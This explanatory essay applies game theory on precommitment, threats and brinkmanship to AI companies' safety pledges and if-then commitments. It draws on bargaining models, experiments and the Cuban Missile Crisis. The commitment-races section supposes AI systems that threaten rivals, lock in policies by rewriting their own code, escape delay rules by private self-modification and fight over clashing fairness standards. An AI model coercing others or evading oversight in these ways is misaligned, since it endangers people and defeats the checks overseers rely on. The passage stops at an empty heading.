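# When Binding Yourself Backfires: Threats, Brinkmanship and Mistaken Pledges in AI Policy

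## Why would anyone bind themselves, and how can it go wrong?

Precommitment means giving up a future option or attaching a penalty to using it. A general who burns the bridge behind his army precommits, and so does a builder who signs a contract with a penalty for finishing late. Economists and strategists study precommitment because it seems to contradict the common-sense view that more options are better than fewer. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard explanation of why more options are sometimes not better in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

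His argument starts with haggling over a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller would accept much less. Any price in between is better for both of them than no sale, so either could be pushed a little further, and each knows this about the other. The buyer can avoid being pushed by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeiting $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. His claim that he won't go higher is now true, which makes it much easier to prove than a bluff, and leaves the seller to take $16,000 or keep the house.

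The game of chicken is a simple model of the idea. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or hold course. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to driver A and the second is its value to driver B.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A holds** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither driver has a choice that is best whatever the other does. If the other driver yields, holding is worth 4 and yielding is worth 3; if the other driver holds, yielding is worth 2 and holding is worth 0. So A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to yield. If A puts that probability at *p*, A can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from yielding and 4*p* from holding, and holding is better only when *p* is above two thirds.

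Now suppose A speeds up until stopping is impossible, and B can see it. A can no longer yield, which removes the top row of the table. B can yield and get 2 or hold and get 0, so B yields, and A gets 4. A gains only by having fewer choices. Schelling described this with a phrase from accident law, saying that A has left B the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

Commitment works only if B sees in time that A cannot stop, and can still swerve. If B never notices the commitment, A has given up flexibility for nothing. Commitment also does not help against someone who cannot understand the danger, or who cannot control the people he speaks for.

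### Threats, promises and pledges

A's commitment in chicken fixes what A will do whatever the other side does, while a threat fixes how A will respond to the other side's choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) reserved the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would clearly rather not do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway. In this sense, a threat is a declared intention to harm the other side, and usually oneself as well, if they refuse a demand.

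That definition explains why threats are hard to make believable. Once the other side has refused, carrying out the threat brings the threatener only harm, and both sides know this in advance. He therefore needs a way to make sure he would go through with it. His threat can work even if he would suffer more than the other side. As Schelling pointed out, the owner of a new car can threaten to smash an old one with it, if the other driver believes him.

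A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold you to it or let you off. Such a commitment can be hard to make. Schelling's kidnapper would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Corporations solve a version of this problem by being open to lawsuits, and a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money. Threats often need promises too. A government that hunts spies without mercy gives them no reason to come forward unless it also promises immunity to those who do.

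A pledge is looser than either. It is a public statement that one will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. AI companies have published many pledges, which become promises in Schelling's sense only if someone can hold the company to them.

Any of these undertakings can be unilateral, holding whatever others do, or conditional, holding only if others do their part or some stated fact is true. "I will send a million dollars to the Red Cross if you will" is conditional. Conditional terms protect against being the only one to act, though each donor may still fear that the other will cheat. Schelling's remedy was to split the gift into many small instalments, so that neither donor risks more than one at a time. Unilateral commitments can make sense even between enemies. Schelling's example was a country about to acquire a decisive surprise-attack weapon, which might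 do well to renounce it, if it could do so believably, before a frightened enemy struck first. Companies also take unilateral steps. The AI developer Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### How firmly different devices bind

The firmest way to bind yourself is to destroy the option of backing out, because nobody can then restore it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, treats the American garrison in West Berlin as close to an example of this. Its seven thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they could not have left gracefully either, and their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the fighting. Nobody could predict where that fighting would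 end, so Berlin was also a case of brinkmanship, which means pressing a demand by raising a shared risk of disaster.

Delegating a decision is a less reliable way to bind yourself. Schelling's house buyer could send an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and will not meet again for months. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in future accident cases. Norway went further in 1949, when a directive ordered officers to mobilise against an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Delegation binds only while the person who delegated cannot reach, overrule or replace the agent. A chief executive who hands a decision to a committee he appoints and can dismiss has not given up much control.

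Contracts bind less firmly than they appear to. In the house sale, the seller can offer the man who holds the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it, and warn him that if he refuses, the house will go for $16,000 and he will collect nothing. The $5,000 penalty would only have transferred money from the buyer to him, so there is always room for a deal to cancel it. Bets with a great many people would bind better because tracking them all down is expensive.

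Public statements are usually the easiest way to bind yourself, but how strongly they bind varies greatly. They work by putting a reputation at stake. Union leaders who have told their members that $2 an hour is achievable may lose their posts if they come back with $1.60, and management knows it. This works only if people can observe both the original position and the final outcome. Vague wording also gives the speaker a way out. Western governments had a commitment to Berlin as a whole, but when the Wall went up, they read that commitment as not requiring them to use force.

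A weak commitment can be worse than none. Schelling modelled commitment as a penalty people attach to their own retreat, and showed that the penalty does nothing unless it outweighs the gain from retreating. In the chicken table, that gain is 2, because a driver who faces someone holding course gets 2 by yielding and 0 by crashing. Suppose A has boasted in public and would now lose face, worth 1, by swerving. If B holds course, A still does better by swerving (1 instead of 0). B can work this out, so B has no reason to treat A's course as fixed. If B holds and A swerves, A gets 1 instead of the 2 A would have got without the boast.

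### Binding oneself against oneself

Some people bind themselves even when they face no opponent, because they distrust their own later judgement. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, finds this idea in the work of the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in the mid-1950s of consumers who "precommit" because they expect to abandon their own plans. Fontaine also finds it in a 1957 game theory textbook, where a dieter bets that he will not break his diet. Schelling added the example of a smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. No one else needs to know about such commitments. An AI company might have the same motive for setting its safety limits before a model exists and before anyone is counting on the revenue. But whoever makes the commitment may later be better informed as well as more tempted.

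### What AI companies have bound themselves to

In a frontier AI safety policy, a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models sets out how it will test them for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if it finds that ability. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sixteen companies committed at the AI Seoul Summit to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce them. Three of these companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies. A later edition of the survey also lists "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight and to update the policies periodically.

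These documents center on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if necessary to ensure this.

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, expects its models to become good at attacking computer networks. It announces two safeguards for any model that can take over the control system of a mid-sized power utility, in a realistic replica, without expert guidance. Larkfield will not release the model until outside testers have spent a month trying and failing to get it to carry out such an attack. It will also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft by criminal gangs, because anyone with a copy could remove the model's training to refuse. If Larkfield cannot store such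 a model safely, it will stop development before a model reaches that level of ability.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether the "if" condition has been met. Carnegie Endowment calls the triggering capability a tripwire, and explains that the most informative test for it is often too dangerous or too slow to run, so evaluators use easier tests. If a model does badly even on those, it is probably far from the tripwire. If it does well, the company can act early and leave itself a buffer. But a model may fail a test that it would have passed with better prompting or more tools, or pass because it has memorised similar problems. Somebody at Larkfield has to judge which of these has happened. Schelling's warning about threats with badly defined limits seems to apply here, because everyone involved may find it convenient to decide that nobody has crossed the line.

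Larkfield's pledge is unilateral. It is conditional on a fact about Larkfield's own model, but it stays fully in force even if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with no safeguards.

The Carnegie Endowment's case for companies making if-then commitments is partly political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, since the sceptics think it will require little beyond some testing. The commitment also gives a company's security staff something definite to prepare for, and gives regulators a rule already tried in practice that they might later make compulsory. If enough developers adopt such rules, they may start to compete on safeguards.

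The early policies differed in how much discretion they left the companies. In 2024, OpenAI's policy allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk with safeguards in place, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's policy described a range of safeguards and let the company choose among them case by case, which would have made a breach harder for an outsider to show. The Seoul signatories had announced that they would have frameworks by the AI summit in France in 2025. The December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have published, still listed six signatories without a published safety framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. This is roughly what Schelling's account predicts when the penalty for retreating from a public statement is small.

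### Three ways for a commitment to fail

Both sides may commit. If B is also going too fast to stop, both drivers get nothing (the bottom right-hand cell). Schelling described a milder case in which two people bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, so there is no sale even though both wanted one.

A rival may exploit the commitment. If everyone knows that a certain driver always swerves, the others can safely hold course every time, getting 4 and leaving that driver with 2. A competitor who knows that Larkfield must wait for its outside testers can plan a release for that month.

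A pledge can also go wrong because it rests on a false forecast. The house buyer committed to paying no more than $16,000 because he believed the seller would accept it. If the seller's real minimum was $17,000, the buyer loses a house he valued at $20,000 and the seller loses a buyer. AI companies that wrote if-then commitments were also forecasting when capabilities would arrive, how soon safeguards would be ready and what their rivals would do by then. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A critic quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

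## What happens when both sides commit?

Schelling warned that anyone who uses commitment to win a negotiation risks taking up "an immovable position that goes beyond the ability of the other to concede". The other side may be too poor to concede, or it may also have committed itself. For example, a union that has promised its members $2 an hour may face an employer who has promised shareholders to pay no more than $1.60. Before making these promises, they could have settled on almost any wage in between, and both would have preferred that to a strike. Now each would rather sit through a strike than retreat.

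This is puzzling because both sides could have foreseen it. The usual explanation in economics is that people taking a public stand rarely know how hard it will be to back down.

### Not knowing whether you can back down

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to turn Schelling's argument into a formal model. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a version that differs only in a detail. Two parties have 100 to divide, and each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets its demand plus half of any remainder. If they add up to more, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick to their demands, neither gets anything.

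In the simplest case, backing down costs either nothing or more than the entire 100, and a party that draws the high cost will never retreat. Larkfield, the hypothetical AI company, might face this gamble if its chief executive tells her staff that she will never sign a government contract with a certain clause. She would learn only afterwards whether they would accept a reversal or resign over it.

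Let *q* be the chance that a party draws the high cost. Dutta proved that for any *q* between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party can improve on alone) in which talks fail with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, talks can fail in every equilibrium. Crawford had already found that some risk is unavoidable when *q* is small.

Trouble is unavoidable when commitments are unlikely to hold. Suppose both parties plan to ask for 50, and one considers asking for nearly everything. If she turns out to be free to retreat, she can still accept the 50 the other side has left her, so she loses nothing. If she turns out to be stuck, she gets almost 100 as long as the other side is free and gives in, which has probability 1 − *q*. On average, that beats the safe 50 whenever *q* is below one half. The other side can reason the same way, so both have a reason to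 abandon the plan to ask for 50.

### Why both try, and both lose

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen simplified the problem in 2008. In their model, as Dutta describes it, each party can try to commit, and chance alone decides whether the attempt works. Suppose again that there is 100 to divide and that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If only one party is committed, it takes everything. If both are committed, they get nothing, and if neither is, they get 50 each.

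If B does not try, A gets 50 by not trying and an average of 90 by trying (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). If B tries and A does not, A gets 50 only when B fails, an average of 10. If both try, A gets 100 when A succeeds and B fails (0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16) and 50 when both fail (0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2), for an average of 18. The table lists the average payoffs, with A's first.

| | B does not try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
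| **A does not try** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **A tries** | 90, 10 | 18, 18 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, each expects 18 instead of 50, and talks fail 64% of the time. This matches the general result of the 2008 model. When an attempt takes a small amount off a side's payoff and succeeds with a probability *q* below 1, repeatedly eliminating inferior choices leaves only one outcome, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*².

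The result does not depend on the 0.8 chance of success. In this example, if trying to commit is free, it multiplies a party's expected share by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the chance that the attempt works, whether or not the other side tries. When both try, each expects 50(1 − *q*²). With a device that works 30% of the time, talks fail 9% of the time and each party still expects 45.5. With one that works 95% of the time, talks fail 90% of the time and each expects less than 5, so both would be better off with a less reliable device.

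If A knows that B's attempt cannot fail, A gets nothing whether or not it tries, so even a tiny cost of trying keeps A out and B gets everything. There is also an outcome in which both gamble. If an attempt costs 1, each party tries 98% of the time, and talks fail about 96% of the time. A little doubt about whether commitments hold removes the one-sided outcomes, because each party then has a reason to try in case the other's attempt fails. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds the condition that the parties can attempt commitment only before negotiations begin.

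### Greedy demands stiffen the other side

The 2008 model assumes that the chance of being stuck with a demand is the same whatever either side demands. Dutta thought this was the model's weak point. People deciding whether to back down weigh the embarrassment against what they would get by doing so, which depends on how much the other side has left them.

Suppose B has demanded 60 and would lose face worth 10 by backing down. If A demands 70, B can concede and end up with 30 − 10 = 20, which is better than nothing. If A demands 95, conceding would leave B with 5 − 10 = −5, so A's larger demand makes B hold firm.

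Dutta analyzed the case where backing down can cost any amount and both parties learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. If both face the same cost, talks never fail in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, talks don't fail as long as high costs are common enough, meaning that a party's cost is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be if costs were spread evenly between zero and the whole prize. Failure remains possible only when low costs are more common than that. In Dutta's model, neither party ever demands everything in equilibrium, whereas both do in the 2008 model.

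Which model fits better depends on what the parties find out in time. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. At the start, nobody knew which way public opinion would go. Rallies and polls then showed enormous support for Hazare. Retreating would have hurt him far more than the government, and the government backed down. If each side had been able to see only the political damage it would suffer itself, as in Crawford's model, both might have held out.

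Failure to agree can also be temporary. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assume that commitments lapse at random. Negotiators still open with incompatible offers, but they reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses, so the loss comes from delay. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

### What people do in the laboratory

Students in a German laboratory did much better than these models would suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students divide 12 euros with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A third of the students played this basic game. In another third, the responder could first bind herself publicly to a minimum share.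 In the rest, both players could bind themselves at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Commitments always held, so two players who claimed more than 12 euros between them could not back down.

A selfish responder who can commit should claim 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 he would get if bargaining broke down. No responder did this, and their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros. When both players could commit, their claims converged on half, and by the last rounds almost all were for 5 or 6 euros. Agreement was then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the game without commitments. According to *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), the published version, late-round efficiency was almost 100% in both games with commitment. But the players had to learn this. When both could commit, the agreement rate rose by roughly two percentage points a round.

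This is good evidence that the ability to commit doesn't by itself lead to collisions. It is weaker evidence against the *q*² result, because these commitments were certain to hold and a proposer had no selfish reason to commit. He could do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's claim. The students also had an obvious fair answer to aim at, and 16 chances to find it.

Experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in the late 1970s and early 1980s removed that obvious answer. In his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) describes how pairs of subjects bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of a cash prize. The prize was typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could exchange messages and offers freely until a deadline, and if they hadn't agreed by then, both got nothing.

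When each player knew only his own prize, almost all pairs that agreed split the tickets 50–50. When both knew both prizes, they could also consider a second fair split, with 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the $20 player, which would give each expected winnings of $4. Agreements then averaged about halfway between the two splits. Across the experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, and failure rates were among the highest where both players knew enough to apply more than one fairness rule. Two defensible ideas of fairness and a deadline were enough to keep some pairs from agreeing, even though no player had a commitment device.

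A third experiment, reported in *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014), gives little support to the prediction that one-sided commitment makes agreement less likely when the parties' costs are private. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for motives other than money.

### Committing before you know enough

In all these cases, someone else sets when the parties commit. If the parties can choose the timing themselves, they may hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could end up racing to bind themselves first, and so commit before they have thought enough.

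Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many more threats. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that has already committed can dictate terms to the one that hasn't.

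What each agent knew about the other when it committed matters more than which committed first. In a game of chicken, if A learns that B has thrown away the steering wheel, A's best response is to swerve. If A had thrown away its own wheel before finding out, B's commitment could not have changed what A did. So learning about B can leave A worse off, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done. Schelling had noticed the same thing about bargaining by letter, where the party known to be unable to receive mail has the advantage because no letter can deter him.

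But the agent needs the information it is avoiding to tell which commitments are safe. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They adopt slightly different definitions of bullying, and when they meet years later, they end up at war.

Suppose the two systems must share 100 hours of computing time, and B has no use for more than 50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, their claims add up to about 117, and each treats the other's claim as an attack. Roth's subjects faced a similar choice between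 fair rules, but they were free to change their minds.

Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though a year later he added that he thought the problem was among the most important to work on. One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and wait. He replies that each of them gains by moving before the others, even though all would gain if everyone learned more first. This shows that agents are under pressure to hurry, but not that the pressure outweighs the value of waiting, and he doesn't estimate either.

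### Could anything slow the race?

One remedy is to refuse to reward people for committing early. In the 100-unit example, A expects 90 from trying to commit when B does not, because B always gives in. Suppose instead that B refuses half the time, and that both get nothing when B refuses. A's expected gain falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 50, which is what A would get without trying. B can therefore remove A's incentive to commit without refusing every time.

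In that example B loses nothing by refusing, because giving in would also leave B with nothing. A shrewder A would demand 80, and B would then have to give up 20 to refuse. That can be worth it for a government that will negotiate with dozens of suppliers, but much less so for a start-up with one large customer. A policy of refusal is also a commitment. It is safer than most, because two parties who both follow it and never try to jump ahead have nothing to fight about. But they need to agree on what counts as jumping ahead, as the computing-time example shows.

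Another remedy is a mandatory delay. Suppose every declaration is public for thirty days before it binds, and whoever made it can withdraw it freely during that time. This prevents a collision between parties who made final offers without knowing about each other's. If A declares on Monday and B on Thursday, A's declaration takes effect first, and B then has three days left to withdraw. The delay still rewards A for being quick, so parties still race to commit first, but they have more time to learn before the result becomes final.

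If both declare on the same day, each can wait for the other to withdraw, and they are back in a game of chicken with a deadline. The laboratory evidence is not encouraging. Roth's subjects could talk until the deadline and often still failed to agree. Chlaß and Miettinen summarise a 2024 experiment in which Chen and colleagues varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own, and found that it made no difference to what responders committed to.

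The delay also needs someone to enforce it. A board can require two meetings before its chief executive issues a public ultimatum, but no one can make voters wait thirty days before they hold a president to what he said on television. If withdrawing the statement during those thirty days would embarrass him, it has bound him from the start. An AI system that could alter its own code in private would escape the rule. A mandatory delay therefore looks useful within an organisation but rather weak between rivals.

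Schelling suggested that negotiators who both fear a stalemate agree to keep their talks secret. Without an audience, neither side can stake its reputation on a demand. But a side whose public is excitable gains from publicity if its opponent's public is not, so it has little reason to agree.

### Imperfect commitments between organisations

Kokotajlo's reasons for worrying more about AI systems than about people also show which parts of his argument carry over. An AI system might adopt a devastating policy just by changing its code. He thinks it is lucky that people mostly can't do this, and gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He also expects some AI systems to be harder to retaliate against than humans and to have less reason to care about their reputations.

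Companies and governments bind themselves through staff, voters, boards and contracts, any of which may relent. In the 2008 model's terms, their *q* is usually well below 1. If Larkfield's staff and a minister's voters would each hold their leader to a rash statement only one time in five, the two leaders would deadlock in 4% of such disputes. Tatur proved in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the result approaches a general form of the Nash solution, much as if neither had tried to commit. The extreme version of the commitment race, in which agents permanently lock in policies after a few moments' thought, applies poorly to organisations like these.

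The milder version applies quite well. Leaders do speak before they know how their own supporters will react or what the other side has just promised, and they may sincerely disagree about which requests are fair. Unlike the drivers in chicken, they can reinterpret what they said. Schelling advised negotiators to help an opponent do this. When he is ready to make a moderate concession, they should show him that it is consistent with his original position, and avoid claiming a victory that would make him regret it. If Larkfield's chief executive has sworn never to accept a clause, the ministry can offer different wording that achieves most of the same purpose and let her say she kept her word.

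When more than two parties negotiate, the outcome also depends on how many of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiations in which each party can declare that it will reject anything below a certain share. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of the gains, and efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to hold. If a majority or supermajority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who asks for too much. A safety agreement that needed every frontier AI developer's signature would fall under the unanimity result. Letting most developers go ahead without the rest would weaken the incentive to hold out, but they might leave out the developer whose models worried them most.

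## How does brinkmanship work, and how much danger does it carry?

When wage talks collapse, both sides lose money but can usually try again, whereas a war between two nuclear powers may leave nobody to bargain. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Threatening to start a nuclear war over a disputed city is an extreme case, because a government that carried out the threat would destroy itself too.

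Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of ruin instead of ruin itself. Suppose two people share a rowing boat and one of them refuses to row. She won't believe the other if he says he will drown them both unless she picks up the oars. But if he starts rocking the boat and won't stop until she rows, she may well start rowing. He doesn't need to pretend that he wants to drown, because the boat could tip over by accident.

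### The threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship relies on what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". It works only if the chance is outside the threatener's control. A government that says it may or may not retaliate, depending on what it decides at the time, has admitted that it is free to do nothing, and its opponent will guess that it would prefer to.

Schelling illustrated pure brinkmanship with an imaginary box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a known probability of setting off a total war. Nobody can switch the box off until the enemy meets the owner's demands. The owner has to be willing to turn the box on but never has to decide to start a war, so the threat doesn't depend on the enemy believing that he would.

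Governments have no such box, but a military crisis has much the same effect. Forces are on alert, ships and aircraft operate close to the enemy, and an officer may misread a radar screen. A country can even put pressure on a stronger enemy by fighting a small war it expects to lose, because that war might grow. Schelling therefore pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. People standing on it can't tell exactly how likely they are to slip, or how much the next step will add to the risk.

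A threat meant to stop someone from acting need not be carried out unless they act, but a threat meant to make someone act usually has to cause harm or danger right away. In Schelling's example, a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to put both men in danger immediately because the hitchhiker would ignore him if he only talked about speeding. He could not make this threat if the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty.

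### How much risk is enough, and how much is too much?

The size of a threat matters mainly because threats can fail, and the threatener may then have to carry them out. The opponent may care more about the issue than the threatener realised, may already have bound himself, or may be unable to stop his own allies and commanders.

Suppose A demands that B give something up. If B yields, B loses 10 and A gains 10. If B refuses, either there is a disaster and each loses 200, or nothing changes. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if B refuses, and let *s* be the chance that B refuses whatever A does.

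B loses 10 by yielding and an average of 200*p* by refusing, so it has a reason to yield only if *p* is above 10/200, or 5%. In general, the opponent has a reason to yield only if the risk exceeds its loss from yielding divided by its loss from disaster.

A has to consider what happens if the threat fails. With probability 1 − *s*, B yields and A gains 10. With probability *s*, B refuses and A has a chance *p* of losing 200. On average A gets 10(1 − *s*) − 200*sp*, which is positive only if

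*p* < (10 / 200) × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

If *s* is 0.4, this ceiling is 7.5%, so a worthwhile threat must create a risk between 5% and 7.5%. If *s* is 0.6, the ceiling falls to 3.3%, and any risk large enough to make B give in is too large for A. With these stakes, the ceiling equals the 5% minimum at *s* = 0.5, so A should threaten only if B is more likely than not to give in.

Even then, A does best with the smallest risk that works. At *s* = 0.4 and a risk just above 5%, A gains about 2 on average. At 6%, A gains 1.2 and B loses 10.8, so together they are 9.6 worse off than if A had made no threat. This total excludes the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. The ceiling depends only on A's gains and losses, so a risk that is acceptable to A may be far too high for the rest of the world.

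A small chance of disaster before B can respond can also wipe out A's expected gain. The hitchhiker needs a few seconds to understand what the driver is doing, and the car could crash before he can comply. At a 6% risk, an extra 0.6% chance of such an early disaster removes all of A's expected gain.

B must also be able to end the danger by yielding. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) stress in *We haven't got but one more day* that the threatener must be able to reverse course very quickly. If B faces a 6% risk by refusing and still faces 3% after yielding, then yielding reduces B's average loss by only 6, which is less than the 10 that B gives up, so B will refuse. If the hypothetical AI company Larkfield skipped its own safety tests to push a rival into a joint pause, the rival's agreement would not remove the danger from models Larkfield had already released.

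The least realistic assumption is that *s* doesn't depend on *p*. Schelling compared it to a world with two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and will stop if the risk of prison is high enough, and those who steal for fun and won't stop. If burglars instead differ by degree, a bigger threat deters more of them, and A might do better with more than the minimum risk.

### What happens when leaders keep doing it

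With *s* at 0.4 and *p* at 6%, one standoff carries a 2.4% chance of disaster, which a leader could reasonably call small. Over twenty such standoffs, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 38%, because the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.976²⁰, or about 62%. The standoffs need not involve the same leader, or even the same countries.

The calculation treats each standoff as independent and equally dangerous. In practice, governments may learn from a bad scare, or may become bolder because the last standoff ended well. Schelling warned against becoming bolder, since surviving a round of Russian roulette is little reason to think it safe. If each standoff carries a 2.4% risk of disaster, nearly every leader who tries brinkmanship will see it end without one, and most will see the other side give in.

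### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The planned force of about forty missiles could have reached most major American cities. President Kennedy learned of the sites on 16 October and spent a week debating with his advisers. The military chiefs wanted a massive air strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, announced it on television on 22 October, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

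The blockade of Cuba could not remove the missiles already there, but Dixit and colleagues argue that it worked as brinkmanship because, though a fairly small step, it put armed forces in contact under orders that neither leader fully controlled. The longer Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev held out, the more likely something was to go wrong.

A good deal did go wrong. The Defense Secretary had told the Navy to run a gentle blockade, but it mostly followed its standard procedures. On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know the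 submarine had one. A crew member said at a conference in Havana forty years later that three officers had to approve the launch and only two did.

That evening Kennedy's brother made the Soviet ambassador an offer. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its own missiles from Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the Turkish part secret. American forces were preparing to attack Cuba in two or three days. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, though he had apparently decided to do so before the offer reached him.

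It now appears that the Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to withdraw its missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but wanted to see whether it could get more. The Americans knew none of this. So for the last three days, both sides ran the worst risks of the crisis largely over the terms of a withdrawal that Moscow had already accepted in principle.

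The people involved disagreed widely about how large those risks were. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it between one in three and one in two. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They thought the American advantage in nuclear weapons was so great that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher figures were right, after learning how much control the leaders had been losing.

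Dixit and colleagues tried to calculate the risk with a day-by-day version of chicken. Each day, each side can concede or hold out. If both hold out, disaster strikes with a probability that rises daily. A side gains 1 if it wins, loses 1 if the other side wins, and loses between 0 and 10 if disaster strikes. Each side knows its own loss from disaster but not the other's. One in ten possible leaders would lose less from disaster than from conceding, so they never concede.

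| Date | Assumed chance of disaster that day if neither concedes | Calculated chance of disaster by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 1% | 1% |
| 22 October | 10% | 19% |
| 24 October | 20% | 30% |
| 26 October | 50% | 46% |
| 27 October | 75% | 53% |
| 28 October | 100% | 58% |

The right-hand column rises slowly at the end because, in most versions of the game, somebody has conceded or disaster has struck by then. The leaders who fear disaster most give in early, so those still holding out are tougher, and the chance that a given side concedes falls from 23% on 26 October to 16% on the 28th. In terms of the earlier example, *s* is rising and the highest risk worth taking is falling just as *p* climbs fastest.

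That pattern is more believable than the figure of 58%. Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses. They found that changing the maximum loss from disaster made little difference, but the assumed daily risks matter a lot, and those look too high. Neither side conceded before 28 October, and under the assumed risks, two sides who held out that long had only about a 4% chance of avoiding disaster until that morning. Surviving a 20% risk would tell us little about whether that estimate was right, but surviving a 96% risk would be unlikely enough to cast doubt on the assumptions. The model also counts an American invasion as certain disaster and leaves no room for a compromise, which is how the crisis ended.

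The near-accidents are better evidence than the model. They make Ellsberg's original estimate look much too low, since by his own account he made it without knowing how much control the leaders were losing. But we can't tell from them whether the true figure was nearer 5% or 30%.

### Anger, pride and self-control

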